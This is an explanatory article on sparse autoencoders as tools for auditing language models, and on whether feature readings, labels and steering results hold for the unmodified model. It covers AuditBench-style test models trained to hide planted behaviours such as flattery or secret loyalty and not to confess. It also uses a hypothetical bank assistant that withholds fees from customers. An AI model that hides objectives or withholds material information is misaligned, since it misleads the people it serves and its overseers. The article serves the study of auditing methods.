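# Whether sparse autoencoder audit findings hold for the unmodified model

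## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is one used to audit a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a large language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can name, called features. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge whether a language model is safe to use, can look at which features are active while the model answers a question, or can turn a feature up or down and see whether the answer changes. Either method may reveal something that the model's answers leave out. But the features belong to the SAE, which copies the model's activity only roughly, and the public uses the model without an SAE. An auditor's conclusions about features may or may not hold for the unmodified model, which is the network as deployed, without the SAE's copy replacing its activity and without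 any feature altered.

### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, predicts the next one. It does this through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer below, updates it using the vectors of earlier tokens, and passes the result to the layer above. The vector the model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation. One model covered in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs from the Qwen Team, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 330 million numbers.

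A neuron is the unit that produces one number inside a layer, and most neurons are hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

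One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model has learned more concepts than it has neurons and represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations instead of with its own neuron. A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. The overlaps between these directions cause little interference as long as each token involves only a few concepts. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so it seems to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.

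Superposition is probably not the only reason that single neurons respond to unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly on A but has to guess among three tokens on the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to both. Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to design language models with readable neurons and instead looked for the directions in a model that was already trained.

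### The encoder, the decoder and what they miss

An SAE is a way of finding such directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. Let x be an activation with n numbers. The SAE has m features, with m much larger than n. Its first half, the encoder, gives each feature i a strength zᵢ:

zᵢ = max(0, rᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here rᵢ is a vector of n numbers and bᵢ a single number, both learned in training. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products, which gives a large result when x points along rᵢ. A feature fires when its strength is above zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

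x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction, c is a fixed vector, and dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction when it fires. A feature therefore has two ends. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the encoder vector as the end that reads from the model's activity and the decoder vector as the end that writes into it, and the two need not point the same way. Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error:

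e = x − x̂

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared length of e. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features (written here for directions dᵢ of length 1), and λ is a positive number that the researchers choose. Without the penalty the SAE would be useless because, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out, an encoder with more outputs than inputs could memorise each activation. The penalty favours rebuilding an activation from a few features rather than many, and researchers hope that those few will match the few concepts present at that token. Newer SAEs often drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features at each token, where the researchers choose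 k; *Qwen-Scope* uses 50 or 100.

A larger λ gives shorter lists of features but worse reconstructions, and no one knows the right balance between the two. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they describe their loss as a stand-in for their actual goal, features people can understand. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The SAEs had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 fired at a given token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to about a third in e.

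The penalty causes some of that error. Suppose a single feature should have strength a. The loss at strength z is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Every strength therefore comes out somewhat too low, a defect known as shrinkage. The missing part of each firing feature ends up in e, along with everything for which the SAE has no feature.

### Where labels come from

Training numbers the features but doesn't name them. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collect passages on which the feature fires. People can't read passages for millions of features, so a language model reads them and writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the tokens on which it fired marked, and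 used the model's description of what the passages had in common as the label. One feature fired on phrases such as "go back to" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. At the prices they paid, a million labels cost about $200.

A second step tests the label by giving it to a language model along with new passages and asking the model to pick out the ones that make the feature fire. If the model does badly, the label is suspect. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the passages that make the feature fire most strongly tend to be clear but too narrow, while labels based on the whole range from weak to strong can become so broad that they mean little.

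Wrong labels can sound plausible. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an earlier method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. New texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but the word "Hates" in film titles did.

Even an accurate label of this kind describes only the texts on which a feature fires, not how the feature affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues report a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts on which it fires have no simple description.

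Which features an SAE learns depends on its training text. An SAE has a fixed number of features and lowers its loss most by using them for common patterns, which, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues, leaves little room for specialised ones if the training text is broad. Auditors mostly care about how a model behaves as an assistant, but assistant chats are often missing from the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues included no chats in the format people use to talk to Claude. The Qwen Team used pretraining data, and for six of its seven models it trained the SAEs on the base model, the version before it is turned into an assistant. The features also depend on the SAE's random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only that starting point for an SAE with 131,000 features and found that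 about 30% of the features were shared between runs.

### Three ways to use an SAE

The simplest way to use an SAE is to read the model's activations. The auditor runs the model as usual, copies x at the chosen layer, and feeds the copy to the encoder to see which features fire. Nothing goes back into the model, so every later layer and the output are exactly what they would have been without the SAE, and the model is unmodified in the strict sense. The auditor can't see anything in e with this method.

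An auditor who wants to know what a feature does will alter it. Templeton and colleagues hold the strength of feature i at a chosen value α, run the decoder, and then add the original error e back before the later layers continue. Because the decoder only adds things up, all the other features and the error cancel out, and the new activation is

x′ = x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

This operation adds a multiple of one direction to the activation. Setting α to zero subtracts the feature's contribution, and a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. The operation is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The vector need not come from an SAE. A common alternative is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers.

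Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the later layers work on activations that the model would not have produced on its own, so this is no longer the unmodified model. Templeton and colleagues typically steered at every token, with strengths between −10 and 10 times the highest value they had seen for the feature in the SAE's training text. They usually needed values outside the range seen in that text to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

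The third use is to replace x with x̂ and run the rest of the model on the reconstruction. Researchers do this mainly to evaluate the SAE. If the model then predicts text much worse, the features miss something the model uses. This too is a modified model, even though no feature has been edited, because x̂ = x − e and the swap therefore removes the reconstruction error e from the activation at every token.

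Auditors often both read features and alter them. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by strength and found one for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English.

### Probes

The main alternative to an SAE as a detector is the linear probe, which is much older and simpler. To build a probe that detects lying, a researcher collects activations from answers already marked as honest or dishonest and trains a classifier that computes w · x + a, where w is a vector of n numbers and a is a single number. A result above zero counts as "lying". The probe uses the raw activation, including whatever an SAE would leave in e, and doesn't change it, so the model stays unmodified. However, someone has to decide beforehand what to look for and gather marked examples of it. Templeton and colleagues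 see the main advantage of SAEs as the ability to train once and get millions of features, some of which may be for things that nobody would have thought to look for.

A feature probe is a classifier trained on the strengths of one or a few SAE features instead of on raw activations. The smallest version, used in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), takes only the strength of a single feature as input. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use a still simpler method. They count the share of tokens in a text at which the feature fires and classify the text as positive if that share is above a cut-off. They treat an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. The encoder formula supports this view, since rᵢ · x + bᵢ has the same form as a linear probe's w · x + a. However, w is trained to separate labelled examples, while rᵢ is trained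 to help reconstruct activations in general.

### Test models

To score an audit, researchers need to know what there was to find, so they build test models trained to have a known hidden objective, behaviour or secret. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of these from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training on either 6,000 sample chats, half of which displayed it, or 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. They then trained the models not to confess.

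The auditor in such exercises is often a language model, called an auditing agent, that is given tools and told to find out what is wrong with the test model. Black-box tools use only the test model's inputs and outputs, for example by writing the first words of its answer for it. White-box tools, such as SAEs, use its internal activity. The SAE tool of Sheshadri and colleagues runs 50 general prompts through the test model, takes the top 50 features at each token, and drops the tokens where those features share no theme. At the end, the agent makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any is right.

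### From a firing feature to a finding

Suppose a bank has a chat assistant that answers questions about loans, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats customers fairly. She writes 200 questions, 40 of them about paying off a loan early, and records which features are active at the last token before each answer. A feature labelled "withholding information from someone" is active on 34 of the 40 early-repayment questions and on 5 of the other 160. She looks up the texts the label was based on and finds news stories about undisclosed payments and scenes from spy novels, so the label seems accurate. She then reads the 40 answers about early repayment and finds that only 3 mention the bank's early-repayment fee, although the bank's instructions to the assistant include it.

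Next she steers the model by holding the feature at zero, and 22 of the 40 answers mention the fee. When she sets the feature to five times its usual maximum, the assistant also becomes vague about interest rates. She writes, "The assistant deliberately withholds early-repayment fees from customers."

Her sentence is about the assistant that customers use. The 3 answers in 40 and the counts of when the feature fired come from that assistant. The idea of withholding comes from a label that another language model wrote after reading novels and news, and the 22 answers come from a model whose activations she had changed. Without the label and the steering, she could still report that the assistant rarely mentions the fee, but she would have no grounds for the word "deliberately".

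## What must be true for a finding about features to hold for the model itself?

The bank auditor's sentence combined several findings, and some of them could be true while others are false. Auditors draw four kinds of conclusion from features:

- **The model represents X.** The assistant's activations contain the information that an answer leaves out a fee.
- **This feature detects X.** The feature labelled "withholding information from someone" fires when the assistant leaves out a fee, and rarely otherwise.
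- **This feature causes behaviour Y.** The assistant leaves out the fee because the feature is active.
- **The model has no X.** No feature for withholding fired in any test, so the assistant withholds nothing.

For each feature they examine closely, Templeton and colleagues want evidence that the concept is present when the feature fires, and separate evidence that altering the feature changes the model's behaviour in a matching way. They also warn against reading much into the existence of a feature for lying, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

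### What each finding needs

"The model represents X" can be a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that someone could work out from the activation whether X is present. This is often true but rarely interesting, since activations contain a lot of information about the text. The strong claim is that later layers use the information. A feature that tracks X supports only the weak claim. The feature's strength is calculated from the model's activation, so the activation must contain information about X. However, a model can represent X even if the SAE has no feature for it.

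For "this feature detects X" to be true, the feature must fire when X is present and not when X is absent, on the kind of text the deployed model will process. The claim doesn't depend on the feature's effect on the model. An auditor who only reads features leaves the model unmodified, so the finding holds for that model as long as the feature keeps tracking X on new text. The finding fails if the label is wrong, or if the feature tracks something that merely accompanied X in the test data.

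To show that a feature causes a behavior, an auditor must compare two runs that differ only in that feature's contribution, and what she can conclude depends on which runs she chooses. Suppose she turns a feature up to five times its usual maximum and the assistant starts to lie. This shows that the later layers produce lies when they receive that activation. The unmodified model may never produce such an activation, so the result does not show why that model lies, or whether it does. To find out, she needs prompts on which the assistant lies and the feature fires without intervention. If the lies stop when she sets the feature to zero, she has much better evidence that the feature causes them. If they continue, the feature may still have contributed, because other directions can carry the same information.

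A finding that the model has no X is the hardest to establish. The auditor's prompts must elicit X, and X must appear at the layer the SAE was trained on. The SAE must also have a feature for X, with a label the auditor would recognise. If any of these conditions fails, the auditor can examine the features and miss X even though the model has it.

### Why steering acts on the real activation

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so one might think that steering with its features only tells us about the reconstruction. For the usual method of steering, this is a mistake. When an auditor holds feature i at the value α, the decoder's output changes by (α − zᵢ)dᵢ. Adding back the reconstruction error then gives the steering formula from the previous section:

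x′ = x̂ + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ + (x − x̂) = x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

The reconstruction cancels, so the experiment acts on the real network no matter how badly the SAE reconstructs x. The encoder affects the experiment only through zᵢ, which sets the step size.

Setting the feature to zero (α = 0) adds −zᵢdᵢ to the activation, which changes nothing at tokens where the feature doesn't fire. Where it does fire, this may still leave some of the activation along dᵢ, because shrinkage makes zᵢ too small.

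If the auditor does not add the error e back, the later layers receive x − e + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ. She has then removed e as well as changed the feature, and removing e could have altered the behaviour.

The algebra doesn't show whether the label of feature i is right or whether the model would ever produce x′ by itself.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and an SAE has a single feature. The encoder reads the first number, and the decoder writes along (1, 0). A later layer reads harm from the second number. At some token the activation is (3, 4). Then

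- the feature's strength is 3,
- the reconstruction is (3, 0),
- the reconstruction error is (0, 4).

An auditor who runs the later layer on the reconstruction gets a harm of 0, but the model itself computes 4, so she would be wrong to conclude that the model has no harm in it.

Now she sets the feature to zero and adds the error back. The new activation is (3, 4) + (0 − 3)(1, 0) = (0, 4), and the harm is still 4. Any other value of α gives (α, 4), with the same harm. She can correctly conclude that the feature does not cause the harm in the real model, even though the reconstruction was useless.

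Suppose next that the two numbers rise together in the test data, so that the activations are (0, 0), (1.5, 2), (3, 4) and (6, 8). This could happen if the first number stood for chemistry and test questions with more chemistry were more dangerous. Harm is now always 4/3 of the feature's strength, so the feature detects it perfectly, but steering the feature still does not change the harm. The detection also works only because the two numbers happen to rise together in this data. The feature would miss a dangerous question about something else, with activation (0, 4), and wrongly flag a harmless chemistry question, with activation (3, 0).

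### Wrong labels

Features are often mislabelled in the same way the chemistry feature would be if someone labelled it "harm". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that fire more strongly on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they chose a few of the words that activated it most strongly and inserted them into text without reasoning. This measurably activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

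Ma and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to 248 features that had passed this test. It wrote texts without reasoning that made a feature fire, and reworded passages of reasoning so that the feature stopped firing. It found counterexamples for all 248. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

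This is a severe test because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. A successful search shows that a label is inexact, but not how often it would mislead anyone on ordinary text. A feature with rare exceptions could still be a useful detector, but calling it a reasoning feature and then drawing conclusions about how the model reasons would be a mistake.

Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation of why SAEs might favour such cues. The sparsity penalty shrinks every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. Suppose λ/2 is 0.2. A cue such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction, then comes out at 0.8. Reasoning takes many forms, so suppose its contribution to the activation also has length 1 but is spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles, with 0.1 in each. The SAE drops all of it, because each strength is below 0.2. If the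 spread is random instead of even, a bound that Ma and colleagues prove implies that at most about 5% of the squared length remains. Real SAEs are more complicated, but the calculation shows how an SAE can lose a complex behaviour and keep the words that usually go with it.

To check a label, an auditor needs texts that contain either the concept or its usual cues, but not both. For the bank's assistant, these could be spy stories that have nothing to do with fees, and dull, friendly answers that leave out the fee.

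### Missing concepts and information left in the error

An SAE may have no feature for the concept an auditor is looking for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four common types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. An auditor can check for a missing concept by collecting labeled examples of it and training a linear probe on the raw activations. If the probe detects the concept and no feature does, the model has information that no single SAE feature captures.

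Information can also end up in the reconstruction error when the SAE does have a suitable feature, for example if the concept is too weakly present to make the feature fire. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear formula that predicts the error e from the activation x, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. The formula would have explained none of the error if the error were random noise unrelated to the activation. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Shrinkage did not account for this result. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions.

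A bigger SAE would make the error smaller, but Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as small ones. The training text may matter more. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, SAEs trained on clinical text left less of this linearly predictable structure in their errors on clinical text than general-purpose SAEs did. Neither result shows whether the error contains anything dangerous, but an auditor can check by training a linear probe on e itself. In the two-number example, where the error is (0, 4), this probe would detect the harm.

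### Patterns that come from the text

An SAE learns from activations, which depend on the input text, so some of its features may reflect patterns in the text that even an untrained network would pass along. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of various sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. In many cases, especially among the larger models, another language model could label the features from the random copies about as accurately as those from the trained models.

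The labels for the random copies seem to reflect which tokens were in the input. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers for each occurrence of a token, so that repeated words no longer matched, the accuracy of the labels fell to near chance. Features in the random copies also tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens, and they did not become more varied in later layers, whereas those of trained models did. A good score for a label like "the word *bridge*" is therefore very weak evidence that the model learned something about bridges. A good score for an abstract label that fits many different wordings is stronger evidence of learning.

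A model with random weights is a good control for the claim that training produced a feature, but in an audit, a better control is usually the same model without the suspicious training. If the feature fires just as much on the same text in that model, its firing isn't evidence of what the suspicious training did. This comparison matters most when the SAE was trained on text that describes the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

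Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which they fixed some parts at random values or let them move only a little. These SAEs scored 0.87 on how well labels fit (ordinary SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 on detecting concepts with individual features (ordinary SAEs, 0.72), and 0.73 on making targeted changes to the model's output (ordinary SAEs, 0.72). An SAE can therefore do well on standard tests without having found the directions that the model itself uses. The result doesn't mean that any random direction is as good as a feature, because the rest of each SAE was free to adapt and the limited movement still let a decoder direction turn by up to 37 degrees. An auditor who steers with a feature should also repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. If these change the behaviour as much, the feature's label can't be the explanation.

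### Steering outside the normal range

A small change to the two-number model makes steering misleading. Suppose harm is the second number plus any amount by which the first exceeds 10. Harm on the test data stays the same, because the first number is never above 6 there. But an auditor who sets the feature to 30 gets the activation (30, 4) and a harm of 24. She would conclude that the feature causes harm, although the unmodified model never produces harm in this way.

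*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates a danger other than large steps, using a small network with three hidden units. For an input u, the units have the values (u, 0, u), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output depends only on the third.

Suppose we run the network with input 1, but replace the hidden units' component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from a run with input 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network gives for an input of 5. The third unit, which alone determines the output in ordinary runs, has not changed, so the replacement only seems to have found where the network stores its input. We can expose this illusion by removing the disconnected first unit from the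 direction and repeating the replacement along (0, 1, 0). The second unit is zero in both runs, so nothing changes.

The same thing can happen in a language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which changing a single direction in one layer reduced the gap between a model's scores for two answers by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole output changed the gap by only 8%. When changing one direction has a much larger effect than replacing the whole output, the experiment has probably activated something that is normally dormant. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and some argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

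Activations outside the normal range are common in experiments. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found them with three popular methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and note that some researchers multiply feature strengths by up to 15. They consider a departure from the normal range harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. Whether a departure undermines a finding also depends on the claim being made. If an auditor only wants to know whether some input to the later layers could make the model lie, a hidden pathway is a legitimate discovery.

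Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways of telling the two apart. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that an altered activation could trigger but no test prompt triggered. They then switched the pathways off to see which experiments had depended on them. The distance between the altered activation and normal ones, the obvious warning sign, was a poor indicator. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway.

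A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron in normal runs with the same answer. They then repeated the altered run with every neuron held within its range and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When the pathway used unusual combinations of ordinary values instead, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

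In models without planted pathways, the results were mostly reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful experiments on the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. But the figure was about 30% for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen searched for a direction that worked but excluded the main directions the model normally uses. None of these experiments used SAE features, but some added a vector to the activation, as feature steering does. The experiments tested grammar and pronouns, so they are weak evidence of how often steering results would be misleading when the behaviour is deception.

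Strong steering can also change behaviour by making the model worse at everything. Jørgensen and Hansen, who are fairly optimistic about steering with features, still describe it as "controlled damage". Researchers can help rule this out by predicting a specific change in advance and comparing it with the effect of a control feature. Liu and Deng used the weights of the SAE and the model to predict which token's score would change most clearly when they set a feature to zero. They paired each feature with a control feature that fired at the same token and had a decoder direction of the same length. Across 16 sets of experiments on two models, the chosen feature had the larger effect on the predicted token in 88–100% of pairs. The median changes in score were 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Liu and Deng had selected features with an unusually clear link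 to particular tokens, so most features would probably do less well.

The bank auditor made no such prediction. When she turned her feature up, the assistant became vague about interest rates, and she took this as withholding. But a damaged model might be vague about anything. If the feature represents withholding, turning it up should make the assistant leave out what the customer would want to know while staying precise about the bank's opening hours.

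## When a feature is turned up, does the model do what the label says?

If a feature's label is right, turning the feature up should make the model produce more of what the label names. Researchers have tried this on thousands of features, mostly to control models rather than audit them. Auditors can still learn from the results, but a model can fail to produce what the label names for reasons unrelated to the label's accuracy.

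### AxBench

Much of the later work uses *AXBENCH*, a benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They took the chat versions of two small open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs for two layers of each. For each layer they drew 500 labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features in which language models wrote most of the labels. They then turned each feature up while the model answered ten general instructions, and checked whether the concept named in the label appeared in the answers.

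The judge was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any zero rating makes the score zero, so 2, 2 and 0 score 0 rather than their ordinary average of 1.33. The right strength differs between features, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

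Wu and colleagues gave the same concepts to rival methods. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers. The other rivals learned from up to 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained it. One of them was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues also tested most methods as detectors, on new texts with and without the concept. To make detection harder, some of the texts without it used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

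| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the given label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using the example texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
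| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

This is a bad result for anyone who wants to control a model with SAEs. Prompting scored more than five times as high as steering with the labelled features. Even steering with the difference between average activations did better, though it won only about 59% of the comparisons on individual concepts, counting ties as half. Holding a feature at a fixed value, as Templeton and colleagues do, scored 0.088, which is worse than adding a multiple of its direction. The SAEs for the 2B model were trained on its base version, not its chat version, which may have lowered their scores, but the scores on the 9B model were no better (0.191 and 0.140).

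The detection scores are better evidence about the labels. A feature with an accurate label should fire on texts that contain the concept, but the features chosen by label scored 0.695, which is poor. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best separated the example texts, detection rose to 0.917. So the SAE had features that detected these concepts much better, although a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, at 0.914. These features did not steer the model any better than the ones chosen by label.

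Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are partly responsible. They think Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss concepts that are more abstract.

### A reply with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the SAE features needed better labels. For labels, they used the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. They ran the posts through Gemma-2-9B and an SAE with 131,000 features, and recorded the share of tokens in each post on which each feature fired. A feature matched a tag well if it fired often in posts with the tag and rarely in posts without it, and they penalized false alarms far more heavily than misses. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that hardly changed the model's next token, and kept the 50 best pairs.

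They then steered with these features at two layers, one of which they hadn't used for any tuning. For each pair they tried 20 strengths on 20 of AxBench's instructions. On several forums the features scored about as well as LoRA, which had scored 0.58 and 0.60 on this model in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the features seem to have lost most of their points for making the rest of the answer worse.

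In one example, a model with a "China" feature turned up answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept and 0 for following the instruction, so the overall score was zero. The answer was useless to a traveler, but it gives an auditor strong evidence that the label "China" is right.

The judge also made mistakes. With an ornithology feature turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a plain, awkward bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also had students rate some answers and found no clear bias in the judge, but the trial was small.

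The choice of steering strength is unlikely to explain much of the difference between Jørgensen and Hansen's scores and AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen stress that they chose the strength separately for each feature, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all of them. Wu and colleagues, however, report in AxBench that they chose it separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to make the choice, but when they steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, the scores stayed close to AxBench's.

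The choice of features clearly mattered. Features chosen by Jørgensen and Hansen's method steered better than random ones when both were tested with the old Neuronpedia labels. The new labels, which are short and familiar, probably helped too. Prompting also scored higher with them than with Neuronpedia's, perhaps because they were easier for the model to interpret.

More surprisingly, removing the check on whether a feature changed the next token lowered the scores only modestly. Matching features to tags, which uses no steering, was therefore enough to find features that steer the model. This may be because the method favours features that stay active through much of a post. Such features are more likely to track the topic than a single word, and the topic affects what comes next.

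This result shows that some features do what an accurate label says, and that AxBench's low average is partly due to labels and selection, but it doesn't show that a typical feature does what its label says. It covers at most 550 pairs, fifty from each of eleven forums, from an SAE with 131,000 features, and the tags are mostly popular topics. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to get good steering from SAEs for another model, Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature usually hasn't selected it this way, and its label probably came from a language model, so AxBench's original scores are a better guide for her.

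### Features that read and features that write

Most labels describe the texts on which a feature fires, so an accurate label can still be a poor guide to steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to patterns in the text the model has read, from output features, which change the text it writes.

To tell them apart, they take the feature's decoder direction and apply the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are a rough guess at what the feature promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

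The output score measures what happens when the feature is active. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. A score near 1 means that the model is almost certain to write one of the feature's tokens next. A score near 0 means that even a strong push doesn't make any of them likely.

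One feature in layer 8 of Gemma fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues turned it up a little, nothing happened, and when they turned it up a lot, the model repeated "school". Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its 20 associated tokens are forms of "hair", and at a suitable strength the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

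"Primary" is a good label for the first feature. Turning the feature up makes the model continue as if it had just read the word "primary", which is often followed by "school". The feature that the bank auditor found could work the same way. If it fires on stories in which someone withholds information, turning it up might make the assistant act as if someone had withheld information from the customer, and urge the customer to ask for the full terms. Steering would then have the opposite effect from the one the auditor expected, even though the label was accurate.

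Few features have high scores on both measures. In the first half of the layers, most features have high input scores and output scores near zero. In roughly the last third, this reverses. In the layers between, both scores tend to be low. Features that score highly on both often promote a word that goes with their main token instead of the token itself. One such feature has "contact" at the top of its list, and steering with it makes the model write "lenses".

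Selecting features by output score improves steering. Arad and colleagues repeated part of AxBench on the 9B model and dropped features with output scores below 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Selection accounts for only part of what Arad and colleagues describe as a two- to threefold improvement. In their own run, the features already scored 0.293 and 0.387 before selection, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Selection raised those scores by 86% and 21%. The comparison with other methods also favors the SAEs, because their average leaves out the concepts whose features failed the cut-off, while the other methods' averages include every concept.

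### Predicting which features will steer

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs with more accurate labels tended to steer better, but the correlation was modest. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, they trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well each SAE's labels predicted when its features fire and how well those features steered the model on AxBench's measure. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two was 0.298, so if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with more accurate labels steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

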